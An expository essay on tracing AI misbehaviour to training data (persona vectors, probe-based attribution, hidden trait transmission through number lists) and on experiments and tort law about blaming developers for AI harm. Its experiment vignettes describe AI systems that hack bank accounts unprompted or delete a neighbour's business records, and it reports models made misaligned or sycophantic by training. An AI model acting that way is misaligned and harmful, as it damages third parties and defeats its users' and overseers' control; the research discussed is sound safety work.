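Before 2025, a developer that fine-tuned a model on insecure code would have expected the model to write insecure code, but had no particular reason to expect it to recommend subjugating humanity. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues, in work with Anthropic, published a method for estimating such effects in advance. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and tests it against others.

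A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as malice or flattery. A developer can use one to screen an example before fine-tuning by comparing the answer in the training data with the answer the model already gives to the same question. The example's score is v · (a − a′), where v is the persona vector and a and a′ are the model's activations on the training answer and on its own answer. With a malice vector, the score is high if the training answer is much more malicious than the model's own. It is near zero if the model would have given much the same answer anyway, in which case training on the example would change little. The developer can calculate the score using only the model as it is before fine-tuning.

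Kowal and colleagues mixed sound and flawed examples in equal numbers, ranked them with this method and several others, and retrained two small open models without the highest-ranked examples. Removing those examples substantially reduced the trait for all four kinds of data they tested, including medical advice and computer code. Scoring 1,000 examples with the persona vector took 142 seconds. Influence functions, an older method that estimates how the finished model would change if one example counted for slightly more, took 1,161 seconds and in many cases did no better.

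The data in those tests was artificial. A summary of *Concept Influence* by FAR.AI, one of the organizations behind it, describes a trial on real conversations that developers use to teach models to follow instructions. Training on all of them made the model more capable but also raised harmful outputs by about 2 percent. An even simpler score, which leaves out the model's own answers, was used to select the safest 5 percent of the conversations. A model trained on those alone was just as capable and much less malicious.

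Features can also reveal a problem after training but before anyone sees bad behavior. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. When only 5 percent were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, although the model scored zero on their test for misalignment. The test detected a problem only when the share of bad examples reached 25 percent for health advice and 75 percent for code.

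A developer that ignored a warning from these tools would find it hard to claim that it could not have known. But it would get that warning only if it were looking for the right trait. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew what misbehavior they were looking for, that it was easy to provoke, and that they studied a short round of fine-tuning.

Inspecting the data can also fail. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can become misaligned by training only on lists of numbers generated by a misaligned model. The researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and 187 (California's penal code section on murder). A developer could read every line of that data and find nothing wrong, but might still know that the numbers came from a model it had reason to distrust. A record of where data came from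 can therefore be useful even when the content looks harmless.

None of these methods would have helped much in the dosage case. A chatbot that confuses weekly and daily drugs isn't malicious, and every example in its training data may have been correct. If the developer's mistake was to include almost no weekly drugs, scoring each example can't reveal that others are missing. A pharmacist with a list of the drugs in the data could have spotted the gap in minutes.

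### Tracing a behavior back to its data

After a model misbehaves, researchers can try to trace the behavior to the training examples that caused it. They can check their answer by removing those examples, retraining the model and seeing whether the behavior goes away.

In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire did this with a fault that nobody had planted. Its *Probe-Based Data Attribution* concerns OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose makers publish its training data and several intermediate versions. One version refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. The next version often complied with requests like this if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Between the two versions, the developers had trained the model on 378,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better.

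Goodfire's researchers calculated how the model's activations differed between complying and refusing, and looked for training pairs that differed in the same way. In the pairs that matched best, the answer marked as better typically went along with an offensive request, and the one marked as worse refused. The researchers then changed the data in three ways and retrained the model each time:

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses |
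|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 best-matching pairs | 63% |
| Keep those pairs but swap "better" and "worse" | 78% |
| Remove everything written by 4 of the 20 AI models that had generated the answers | 84% |

This is probably the most useful kind of result for assessing a developer, because it leads to decisions that people made or delegated, such as choosing those 20 models as sources and using a marking procedure that sometimes rewarded compliance with harmful requests. It is also evidence of what a developer could do, since scoring all 378,000 pairs cost about $30 in computing once the researchers had built their probe. But they had to know about the fault before they could build the probe, and the result doesn't show whether anyone at the developer had noticed the badly marked pairs.

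Other behaviors have no such compact cause. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned another OLMo model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, which made it misaligned about 45 percent of the time. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, repeating each test 12 times with different random settings. Removing a random fifth made almost no difference. Removing the fifth that their method ranked as most influential lowered the rate to about 40 percent, and removing the fifth ranked as least influential raised it to almost 55 percent.

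The ranking therefore reflected real differences in influence between examples, but the model stayed badly misaligned whichever fifth Paulo and colleagues removed. It would make little sense to say that any one example was necessary for the harm. It is much more plausible to say that the decision to train on the whole collection was. They also found that the most influential examples differ from one model to another, so a developer can't simply reuse a list of dangerous examples made for another model.

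Some attempts at tracing have failed. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing up to 60,000 traced examples barely reduced models' tendency to agree too readily with users, although the same method works on other behaviors. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tests most of the standard methods on ordinary chatbot habits and finds that, for most habits, no method beat removing examples at random. One habit was telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2 percent of the training documents contained the relevant words, but removing 10 percent of the documents, chosen by these methods, did not make the phrase any rarer. A habit like that may come from the general tone of thousands of conversations rather than from a small set of examples that tracing could find.

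The methods are least reliable for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a known cause by rewarding a small model for replying to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the nonsense word "QZXBT." In a closely matched earlier experiment, removing the rewarded answers and retraining had weakened the habit, while removing random answers had not, so there was a real cause to find. But a crude ranking based only on how much each training step changed the model, ignoring the habit, did about as well as the methods designed to find the cause. Three runs with identical settings produced the habit 100, 40 and 70 percent of the time. In one run, the assessment of one method changed when the trained model generated a fresh batch of answers. A company that presented a single run as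 proof of where a behavior came from would be claiming too much.

The stage of training that produced a behavior may be easier to find than the specific examples responsible, and it can be nearly as informative about the developer. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) looked for the source of chatbots' denials that they are conscious. In the open models it examined, the stock denial was almost absent from the trillions of words of pretraining text but common in the small set of sample conversations used later in training. Nobody can say why a particular sentence is on the internet, but in the sample conversations "every presence of a sentence inside reflects a *decision*." This is a sensible rule of thumb, though a decision to include 100,000 conversations isn't a decision about each sentence in them. Šekrst could count the denials only because the developers had released their training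 data, and the makers of the leading commercial models don't release theirs.

### Several explanations for the same evidence

Even a successful intervention may have more than one explanation. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetized and one not. They look and weigh the same, so an observer needs a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, two explanations of a model can fit every test run so far but predict different results on a test nobody has run.

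If the daily-dosing feature were the mechanism behind the mistake, suppressing it would produce the answer "once a week." But suppressing it might also produce that answer if the mistake arose elsewhere and the suppression happened to activate a different route to the right answer. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes a study that demonstrated this kind of illusion. The researchers changed what looked like the right pattern in a model and got exactly the result they expected, but they got the same result by changing a different pattern.

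Researchers can rule out such possibilities only by making assumptions, for instance that their change opened no other route, or that the autoencoder's features are the parts the model really uses. Lin and Liu audited ten interpretability papers, including two of Anthropic's on sparse autoencoders, for disclosure of such assumptions. None had a section stating them. Six discussed them in part, and four did not state them explicitly. None included a test that could have shown its causal claim to be false, although three partly examined how much their conclusions depended on the assumptions. Eight treated a measure of how well their explanation fitted the model, wholly or in part, as though it established the cause.

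Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately and had only one person code them, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. They followed up with 30 papers and two coders, and again report that no paper had a section on its assumptions. However, the coders worked from abstracts and basic details such as the title, which would seldom reveal whether a paper had such a section. The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these numbers. Anyone who cites one of these papers to show that a certain kind of feature causes harm also relies on the paper's assumptions, and can't easily check them if the paper doesn't state them.

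The common assumption that a model has one correct set of features looks doubtful. Lin and Liu cite evidence that when researchers train a large and a small autoencoder on the same data, about a third of the large one's features are missing from the small one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, just as a biologist can correctly study an animal's organs or its cells. So if one expert finds a daily-dosing feature and another finds separate features for tablets, mornings and arthritis, both may have described the model accurately. Their disagreement would matter if a legal case relied on a feature's label, for example if a lawyer told a jury that the chatbot contained a "reckless advice" feature. A researcher, not the developer, writes such a label to summarize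 the texts that activate the feature.

Long outputs are also hard to explain because a model produces text one word at a time. The woman's overdose depended on a single word, but Bowen Wan's family complains of a whole schedule for coming off a medication. Researchers could trace individual words in such a schedule, but they would still have to explain how thousands of them added up to a dangerous plan. Nautiyal had a similar problem on a small scale. He found a clear training signal for "QZXBT" when he measured it at the word itself, but lost it when he measured whole responses, because the word was such a small part of them.

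The table shows how these methods bear on the questions that people are likely to ask after a harm like the overdose.

| Question about the harm | Evidence needed | Do current methods supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did this feature help cause this answer? | The same question put to the same version of the model with the feature changed, and a comparison with other features | Often, if the answer turns on a few words and someone kept that version |
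| Was the feature the whole cause? | Tests that rule out other routes to the same answer | Rarely |
| Will other users get similar answers? | Answers to many similar questions | Yes, through ordinary testing, though a trace can suggest which questions to try |
| Did certain training data cause the behavior? | A model retrained without that data | For some behaviors, if the data is available and someone pays for the retraining |
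| Did a gap in the training data cause it? | A model retrained with the missing examples added | Retraining can test this, but methods that rank existing examples won't find the gap |
| Could the developer have predicted it? | A method that existed at the time, applied to the data the developer had | Partly, for traits it knew to look for |
| Did the developer know about the problem, and was it careless? | Test results, internal messages and records of the decision to release | No |

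## How people assign blame when an AI causes harm

If the woman with arthritis sued, a jury might hear about the daily-dosing feature and then have to divide the fault among the developer, the pharmacy chain and the woman herself. Jurors would rely on their ordinary ideas about causes and blame. Judges also often use common sense to decide questions of causation, as Carro and Lagnado (2026) point out in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Several teams have therefore run experiments on whom people blame when an AI system causes harm. The results can help predict how a jury would use an explanation of the system's behavior, though they don't establish whom people ought to blame.

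### An agent with reasons or a piece of machinery

An explanation could shift blame toward the AI system or toward its developer. People might blame the system more and its developer less if the explanation makes the system look like someone who acted for reasons. They might instead blame the developer if it makes the system look like a machine.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, worry that explaining a system's decisions could lead people to blame the system rather than its designers. They discuss systems that make a decision about a person, such as whether to reject her job application, and then explain it to her. Supporters hope these explanations will help people trace responsibility back to humans. Lima and colleagues draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that we blame people in response to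 the reasons they acted on. A system that tells an applicant it rejected her because she lacks experience seems to have had a reason, and the explanation doesn't mention the designers, so she may respond to the system as she would to a prejudiced or careless manager. The explanation may also make the system seem more capable than it is, and people tend to blame those who could have prevented a harm.

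People may also wrongly blame the person affected by the decision. Some explanations describe what would have changed the result. For instance, a bank might tell an applicant that its system would have approved her loan if she had offered more collateral. This makes the result seem within her control, even if she had no more collateral to offer. Similarly, if the developer in the dosage case announced that the chatbot would have answered correctly had the woman typed the drug's full name, the statement could be true and still make the overdose sound like her mistake. Lima and colleagues point out that designers choose which explanations people see, so a company could choose the ones that suit it. They recommend binding regulation to stop designers from escaping responsibility, and models simple enough for people to follow from the start, because those keep the designers' decisions visible.

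Their argument is about explanations that a system gives of its own decisions. A trace by outside researchers is a different kind of explanation, and its effect on a jury depends heavily on how it is worded. "The model assumed that the drug was a daily one" makes the chatbot sound like a careless pharmacist. Jurors would find it harder to get angry at the chatbot if the same finding were worded as "a pattern associated with daily dosing was active."

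Carro and Lagnado discuss an idea that supports the opposite prediction. When a person's act leads to harm through an intermediate link, people may treat the link as a mere mechanism and hold the person responsible if it passes on the person's influence predictably, but they may hold the link responsible if it seems to make its own decisions. A mechanistic explanation of an AI system might therefore move blame back toward the people behind it. Carro and Lagnado offer this idea as a possible explanation of their results, which is weaker support than a direct test would give. The idea resembles Greene and Cohen's prediction about offenders, except that an AI system has a maker who can be blamed instead.

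People seem to regard AI systems as slightly responsible. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans to rate a selection from 26 entities, 14 of them AI systems. Participants rated how wrong it would be for each entity to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. Of the AI systems, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving got the highest combined rating, about the same as a chimpanzee and below a corporation. Ladak and colleagues think that if people saw an AI system as being as responsible as a corporation, there would be a serious risk of them excusing its developers. Participants rated no AI system that highly, but they were not judging a particular accident.

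### A rejected applicant and a missed heart attack

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, who helped develop the 2022 argument, later tested whether explanations change blame. Their paper, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), reports three experiments with 1,153 people in total. Participants rated how much blame an AI system, its developer and its user deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. The "user" was the organization that relied on the system, so its position is closer to the pharmacy chain's than to the patient's.

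In the first experiment, 209 people read that a technology firm's AI system had rejected a software developer called Taylor. Depending on the version, the system gave no reason, an ordinary reason (she lacked the necessary experience) or a discriminatory one (she was a woman). In the second, 406 people read about a hospital whose AI system classified Taylor as a non-critical patient although she had symptoms of a heart attack. The system again gave no reason, an ordinary one (she had no pre-existing conditions) or a discriminatory one. In some versions a doctor eventually saw her and prescribed medication, and in others she died after waiting eight hours. The third experiment, with 538 people, added patients with signs of kidney failure and explanations based on race. The researchers included race because doctors sometimes use it in decisions about kidney disease, whereas no employer would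 admit to rejecting a woman for being a woman.

When Lima and colleagues combined the three experiments, they found that an ordinary explanation did not change how much people blamed the AI system, the developer or the user. A discriminatory explanation raised blame most for the developer, somewhat for the user and hardly at all for the AI system. Taylor's death mainly increased blame for the hospital. The researchers suggest that people may blame each party for what it controls, since a developer has more control over how the system makes decisions and a hospital over where the system is used and whom it can hurt.

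This counts against the 2022 argument, at least for short explanations. People did not blame the AI system more when it gave its reasons, even outrageous ones. The experiments also give little support to the hope that explanations alone will help the public identify the responsible humans. People blamed the developer more only when the explanation revealed that something wrong had happened inside the system. Those who read no explanation could not have known that Taylor's sex had made any difference.

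In the dosage case, the trace is more like the ordinary explanation. According to the trace, a pattern associated with daily dosing produced the answer, which is unfortunate but not scandalous. If researchers had found that the chatbot recommended more tablets when the pharmacy had too many in stock, jurors would probably have been much angrier with the companies. Morse would expect this, since he thinks a causal explanation matters when it reveals a fact that already bears on responsibility.

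The third experiment also came close to testing a training-history explanation. Some participants read a sentence saying that the AI system had learned which patients to prioritize without explicit rules from its developer. Lima and colleagues expected this to make the system seem more autonomous, but it hardly changed how much control people thought the developer had. It didn't change blame either, but we can conclude very little from that, because the sentence had failed to change the belief that was supposed to affect blame. One sentence may have been too little. It also described learning only in general terms, leaving out what data the developer had used and whether anyone had tested the result.

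Participants' explanations for why they blamed or excused the AI system are more suggestive. Lima and colleagues sorted 993 of them into categories. People who stressed that the system had only followed its programming, or that humans had developed it, blamed it about one point less than others did and blamed the developer about half a point more. This fits the idea that seeing an AI system as a machine directs attention to its maker. But participants weren't assigned to think about programming, and someone who was already angry with the developer might have mentioned it as a justification.

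The comments also suggest that people can blame an AI system without blaming its developer less. Participants who thought it made sense to blame the system blamed it about as much as they blamed the humans, and they blamed its developer slightly more than other participants did. In all three experiments, participants thought the system had less of a duty to make sure the decision was right than the developer or the user did.

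### A bank, a user and a developer

The AI system in those experiments made a decision about somebody, whereas Carro and Lagnado studied one that commits a crime. In their basic story, a man asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly," and it decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. British and American participants rated, from 0 to 100, how far each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution. The researchers changed the story in five studies to see which details mattered.

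In Study 1, 50 people read the basic story. On average, they rated the AI system 80.4 for causing the losses and 78.4 for blame, and rated Brown 42.2 and 45.0. Many who explained their answers referred to what each party had intended or foreseen, or said that hacking is wrong.

Study 2 varied how much the AI system decided for itself. When Brown explicitly told it to break into the bank, participants blamed him far more than the AI system (86.8 against 47.5). When he made only the vague request, they blamed the AI system more, as in Study 1. In another version, he only mentioned that he needed money for a political campaign, and the system decided to acquire money because it would increase its own influence. Although this system chose the goal as well as the method, participants blamed it no more than the one that chose only the method. They seem to have cared much more about who decided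 to hack the bank than about who first thought of making money.

Study 3 reversed the roles, so that the AI system gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. When the system told him only to make money and he chose to hack the bank, his blame score was 93.9 and the system's was 25.9. Brown's score was 49.7 in Study 2, when he made the same vague request. When the system explicitly told him to hack the bank, people still blamed him more than the system, although in Study 2 they blamed the person who gave that instruction more than the AI system that carried it out. So people are more willing to treat an AI system than a person as someone else's instrument, and their blame doesn't depend only on who is nearest to the harm.

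Study 4 added a developer. In the version where Brown explicitly ordered the crime, the developer had discovered in testing that its system could suggest ways to attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version with the vague request, the developer had not done the security tests that experts said could have predicted the failure. This time Brown had also gone grocery shopping and left the system unsupervised. Study 5 removed the developer and split the AI system into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and a separate tool, which carried them out. The table shows the average ratings for the vague request in each study.

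| Version of the story | Brown: cause, blame | AI system: cause, blame | Developer: cause, blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic story (Study 1) | 42.2, 45.0 | 80.4, 78.4 | not mentioned |
| He wanted money for a political campaign (Study 2) | 50.9, 49.7 | 79.5, 73.8 | not mentioned |
| Developer had not tested enough (Study 4) | 38.1, 36.4 | 73.3, 68.5 | 81.8, 82.2 |
| AI system split in two (Study 5) | 25.0, 28.2 | language model 68.7, 69.9; tool 78.4, 79.3 | not mentioned |

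Carro and Lagnado compare Study 4 with Study 2 and conclude that adding a developer lowered Brown's ratings but left the AI system's largely unaffected. The evidence that it lowered Brown's ratings is weaker than it looks. The two studies used different people, whose average ages were 46 and 38, and the story in Study 2 included Brown's political campaign, which Study 4 left out. Study 1 also left out the campaign, so it may be the fairer comparison. Brown's causal rating was only about four points lower in Study 4 than in Study 1, and his blame rating about nine points lower. Differences this small could easily be due to chance in samples of this size. But in Study 4 Brown had left the system unsupervised, which gave people a new reason to blame him, so the developer may have had a larger effect than this comparison suggests.

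Participants blamed the developer more than the AI system that robbed the bank, and more than twice as much as Brown. They blamed the developer about as much for releasing a system it knew was dangerous (77.8) as for not testing enough to find out (82.2), though they rated the harm as more foreseeable when the developer knew of the danger (80.8) than when it hadn't tested properly (61.7). The two versions differ in other ways, especially in whether Brown was a criminal, so they don't isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge. But if jurors think like this, a company would gain little by avoiding tests so that it could later say it didn't know.

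Carro and Lagnado see their results as evidence against a responsibility gap, because participants held people responsible even when an autonomous AI system did the damage. But the developer in the story was always at fault, so the study did not test cases with a careful developer, where a gap seems most likely.

Of these experiments, Study 5 comes closest to giving a mechanistic explanation, because it describes parts of the system and what each one did. Carro and Lagnado report that splitting the system lowered its causal rating from 79.5 to 68.7. But 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The researchers say they averaged the ratings for the language model and the tool, and since the tool got 78.4, that average would be about 73.5. The AI system's rating therefore fell by roughly six points, a little over half of the reported drop. Brown's rating fell much further, from 50.9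 to 25.0, and even compared with Study 1 the drop is too large to attribute to chance. Participants rated each party separately and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so they did not have to lower Brown's score when they had more parts to rate.

The researchers suggest that people spread responsibility across the system's parts and so assign less to the user. If that is right, a detailed account of a chatbot's internals could make a jury more lenient toward the patient. It might also make the jury more lenient toward a developer, or less lenient by reminding them that somebody assembled the parts. Study 5 doesn't test either possibility, because its story doesn't mention a developer. When Brown had ordered the crime himself, splitting the system into parts did not significantly change how people rated him, so an account of the parts probably won't help a defendant whose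 guilt is obvious.

### Jurors who may not blame the AI

A juror in a real case can think that a chatbot was partly at fault, but the chatbot won't appear on the verdict form. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) investigated where its share of the blame would go. (This is a different Nguyen from the one who examined OpenClaw.) They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree and trained them to recognize legal fault, which they defined as a lack of care that made a difference to the outcome and led to a foreseeable kind of harm. Each participant then judged two of these four cases, all of which cost the victim $100,000:

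- An obsessive fan used AI and other software to clone an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one of the recordings to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan, ignored its warning to see a doctor, and also fasted on a friend's advice.
- An editor uploaded a novelist's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers.
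- A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website, and it deleted a neighboring shop's business records.

Participants first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI system, the company that both developed and deployed it, and the system itself. The researchers then told participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

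Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI system some of the fault at least once. Some of their comments resemble the two predictions about explanations. One participant saw the system that deleted the files as something like a reckless employee, giving it 65 percent of the fault because it hadn't checked with anyone first, and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another was thinking about training, and gave the system that leaked the manuscript only 20 percent because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that."

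Three participants happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript in exactly the same way, but responded differently when they could no longer blame the AI system:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One gave the AI system's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | not allowed |
| One raised everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | not allowed |
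| One moved blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | not allowed |

The proportional figures come from dividing each party's original share by 85, the total left after removing the AI system's 15. The company's share, for example, becomes 40 ÷ 85, or about 47 percent. The last participant instead lowered the company's share by ten points, despite having learned nothing new about what the company did.

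These differences would affect how much the novelist could collect. In a state that reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault and makes each defendant pay only for its own share, the first participant's verdict would award him $90,000, including $55,000 from the company. The last participant's verdict would award him $75,000, including $30,000 from the company. If the editor had no money, the novelist would collect only the company's share.

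Nguyen and colleagues call this shift "blame leakage," and they measured it in two ways. If the company ought to take over the AI system's whole share, then some of that share leaked to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 judgments that had faulted the system, or 73 percent. If it is enough for everyone's share to rise in proportion, there was leakage in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 percent. (The second calculation leaves out two judgments that had given the AI system all of the fault, since there was nothing to scale up.)

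The 73 percent figure depends on the moral view that the company should absorb the AI system's full share of the blame, which many people would dispute. A juror who removes the AI system and keeps everyone else's shares in proportion has not judged the victim more harshly. The researchers offer reasons for the view, such as that an employer has to answer for an employee's share of the fault, but they don't commit to it. The 27 percent figure is better evidence that blame moves toward victims and users, although it represents only about 7 percent of all the judgments in the experiment. Some of those participants may also have changed their minds for unrelated reasons. Everyone was told to leave out the AI system, so no comparison group shows how much answers would have changed without that instruction.

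Nguyen and colleagues found that participants' beliefs about AI minds correlated at most weakly with how much fault they assigned to the AI system in the story. The study measured these beliefs by asking how capable participants thought the AI systems they use every day were of planning, self-control, pain and pleasure. The result counts against the idea that explanations lead people to blame AI systems by making them look like agents, but not decisively. The questions were about familiar chatbots rather than that system, and Carro and Lagnado cite an earlier study in which seeing a mind in an AI system increased blame for it and reduced the human's accountability.

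Each person's or company's ability to prevent the harm mattered more. Participants judged whether each one had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it with reasonable effort. Among those who had caused harm unintentionally, those with more duty and ability to prevent it were assigned at least as much fault as those with less 84 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. If a trace affects a jury's verdict, it may do so mainly by changing jurors' views on whether the developer could have prevented the harm.

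Participants in the manuscript case also read a rough history of the system's training. The company had trained it on users' uploads unless they opted out, and the system had memorized the novel. Participants still assigned the AI system some of the fault in about 40 percent of judgments, the highest rate in the four cases. People can evidently know that a company's decision produced a behavior and still blame the AI system for it. But everyone who judged this case read the same history, so the experiment can't show whether they would have blamed the system more without it.

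In a final stage, Nguyen and colleagues explained how the percentages of fault would determine compensation. Some participants learned about rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect, such as one that denies a victim any compensation if he is even 1 percent at fault. Few changed their verdicts enough to get around the rule they had learned. The new percentages crossed a relevant threshold in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned only about gradual rules. The participants who did cross it never mentioned the money. One raised the company's share from 10 percent to 51, the point at which it could have to pay for the user's share too, and justified this by supposing that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, which the story never said. A juror who already wanted the developer to pay might similarly cite a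 trace as a respectable reason for a verdict reached on other grounds.

Based on these results, Nguyen and colleagues propose making companies and users who are careless with generative AI jointly liable, so that a victim could collect everything he is owed from whichever can pay. This would protect the victim when blame moves to a user who can't pay, but not when it moves to the victim. In 23 of the 97 judgments, blame moved to the victim but not to the user.

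The participants read a short summary of agreed facts and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing witnesses and argue with one another. The sentencing experiments with brain evidence have the same weakness.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies showed people a trace of a model's internals together with an account of the training that produced them. Lima and colleagues used explanations about a sentence long, supposedly from the AI system. Carro and Lagnado described two parts of a system but nothing inside the language model, and Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the training history. The dosage case would suit an experiment that combines a trace with a training history.

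Everyone would read about the same overdose, and half of the participants would also read about the trace. The other half would read an equally long technical passage about how chatbots produce text, in case people are simply impressed by technical detail. Within each half, a third would learn nothing about the training. Another third would read that the developer had used almost no examples of weekly drugs and had never tested for the problem. The rest would read that it had used plenty of examples and tested them carefully, and that the error had survived only for one rare phrasing. That makes six versions of the story, and the most useful comparisons would be these:

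| Comparison | What a difference in blame for the developer would mean |
|---|---|
| Trace or no trace, with no training history | The trace changes blame by itself |
| Careless or careful training, with no trace | People respond to what the developer did |
| Trace or no trace, with careful training | The trace changes blame for a developer that took care |

The training history would have to describe particular decisions. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, a 2025 paper on tracing a model's behavior to stages of its training, warns that such results are not definitive evidence of individual fault, because one stage may reflect many earlier choices about data, labeling and other matters. Participants should therefore be told who decided to leave out the weekly drugs and what those people knew at the time. The experimenters should also check that participants understood and believed the history,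 because in Lima and colleagues' third experiment the sentence about learning seems to have made little impression.

Participants should rate the developer, the pharmacy chain, the patient and the chatbot separately for cause, blame and foreseeability. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) instead uses a ranking that combines the developer and the deployer into one entry. A ranking would miss a drop in blame for everyone, and combining the two would hide a shift in blame from the pharmacy chain to the developer. Participants could then divide the cost of the hospital stay, once with the chatbot included and once without it.

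Such a study would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly 16 ÷ d² people in each, where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. Carro and Lagnado planned their third study around a difference of half a standard deviation, which by this formula requires 64 people per group. The effect of a trace may well be smaller. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would take 400 people per group, or 2,400 for all six versions. A study with only 64 per group that found no difference could have missed an effect that small.

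A follow-up could test whether the wording of the trace affects blame. One group would read that the chatbot "assumed" the drug was taken daily, and another would read that a pattern associated with daily dosing was active. If the first group blamed the chatbot more and the developer less, that would support the 2022 warning about explanations that make a system look like an agent. Another version could add an expert for the developer who disputes the trace, as would probably happen in court.

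Judging by the existing experiments, the training history would probably affect blame for the developer much more than the trace would. People blamed developers more when they learned that something discriminatory had happened inside the system, and they blamed a developer heavily for neglecting its tests, but an ordinary explanation had no effect on blame. The effect of a trace on blame for a careful developer is hardest to predict. Participants would know that the developer had tested the chatbot well, but they would also have read about a specific fault and how easily researchers corrected it. If that made them blame the developer more, they would be judging it by what researchers learned only after the overdose.

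## What a traced mechanism would prove in a lawsuit

Negligence law forbids that kind of hindsight. Jurors have to ask what a careful developer would have done before the overdose, given what it could have known then. Strict product liability sometimes allows more hindsight. Under either rule, the woman with arthritis has to prove that each of several facts is more likely true than not. Persuading a jury that the developer seems to be at fault isn't enough. A trace is good evidence of some of those facts but irrelevant to others.

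### From the company's decision to the hospital

Negligence and strict liability both require causation. In the woman's case, that means a chain of events:

1. The developer chose how to train the model.
2. The training gave the model a strong daily-dosing feature.
3. The feature led the model to answer "every day."
4. The woman followed the answer.
5. The extra tablets poisoned her.

The trace is evidence that the feature led to the answer. Her blood tests and the empty blister packs are evidence of what happened afterward, and only a training history can connect the feature to the developer. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that plaintiffs may find it hard to link a developer's actions to a model's behavior and then to an injury. In *Responsibility Attribution for AI-Mediated Damages with Mechanistic Interpretability*,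 Kästner, Cordes and Zech (2024) discuss using interpretability to decide who is responsible for such damage. Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, which piecemeal explanations don't provide. A plaintiff needs less than that, because she has to explain only one answer to prove causation.

However, the usual experiment doesn't quite fit the legal test. Researchers show what a feature does by suppressing it. In a negligence case, the court has to ask whether the woman would still have been poisoned if the developer had taken reasonable care. A careful developer would not have suppressed a feature it didn't know about. It would probably have fine-tuned the model on more examples of drugs taken weekly, and the model might still have made the same mistake.

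Experts could test this by repeating the fine-tuning. Suppose they do so ten times with the developer's original data, changing only the random settings, and the model gives the wrong dose in eight runs. They then add a sensible number of weekly drugs and repeat it ten more times, and the model gives the wrong dose in two. If e₁ is the error rate with the original data and e₀ the rate with the better data, the share of errors due to the missing drugs is roughly (e₁ − e₀) ÷ e₁. Here that is (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or 75 percent, so the missing drugs more likely than not caused the woman's overdose. If the better data still produced the wrong dose in five runs out of ten, the share would be only 37.5 percent, and she would need other evidence. (Real experts would want far more than ten runs.)

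### The price of a precaution

The woman also has to show that the developer breached its duty of care. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge's owner had been careless to leave it unattended in a busy harbor, where it broke loose and sank. He reasoned that a person should take a precaution when its burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

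B < P × L

Suppose the developer could have paid pharmacists $200,000 to test the chatbot on several thousand questions about medicines. Without the test, there was a 2 percent chance that dosing errors would cause $50 million in harm to patients. The expected loss was 0.02 × $50 million, or $1 million, which is five times the cost of the test. By Hand's formula, the developer would have been careless to skip the test.

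The calculation assumes that the test would have removed the whole risk. If it would have removed only half, it would still have saved an expected $500,000. The test would not have been worth its $200,000 cost if it would have removed less than a fifth of the risk. Strictly, the burden should also include the cost of correcting whatever the test was likely to find.

A trace can be good evidence of whether skipping the test made any difference to this patient, though it is weak evidence of how likely the harm seemed beforehand and no evidence of what the test would have cost. If the daily-dosing feature determines the answer for every weekly drug, ten questions about such drugs would have exposed the problem. But if it does so only when somebody misspells one drug's name, the pharmacists would probably have missed it. The developer would still have been careless to skip the test, but the negligence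 claim would fail because that carelessness would not have caused the overdose.

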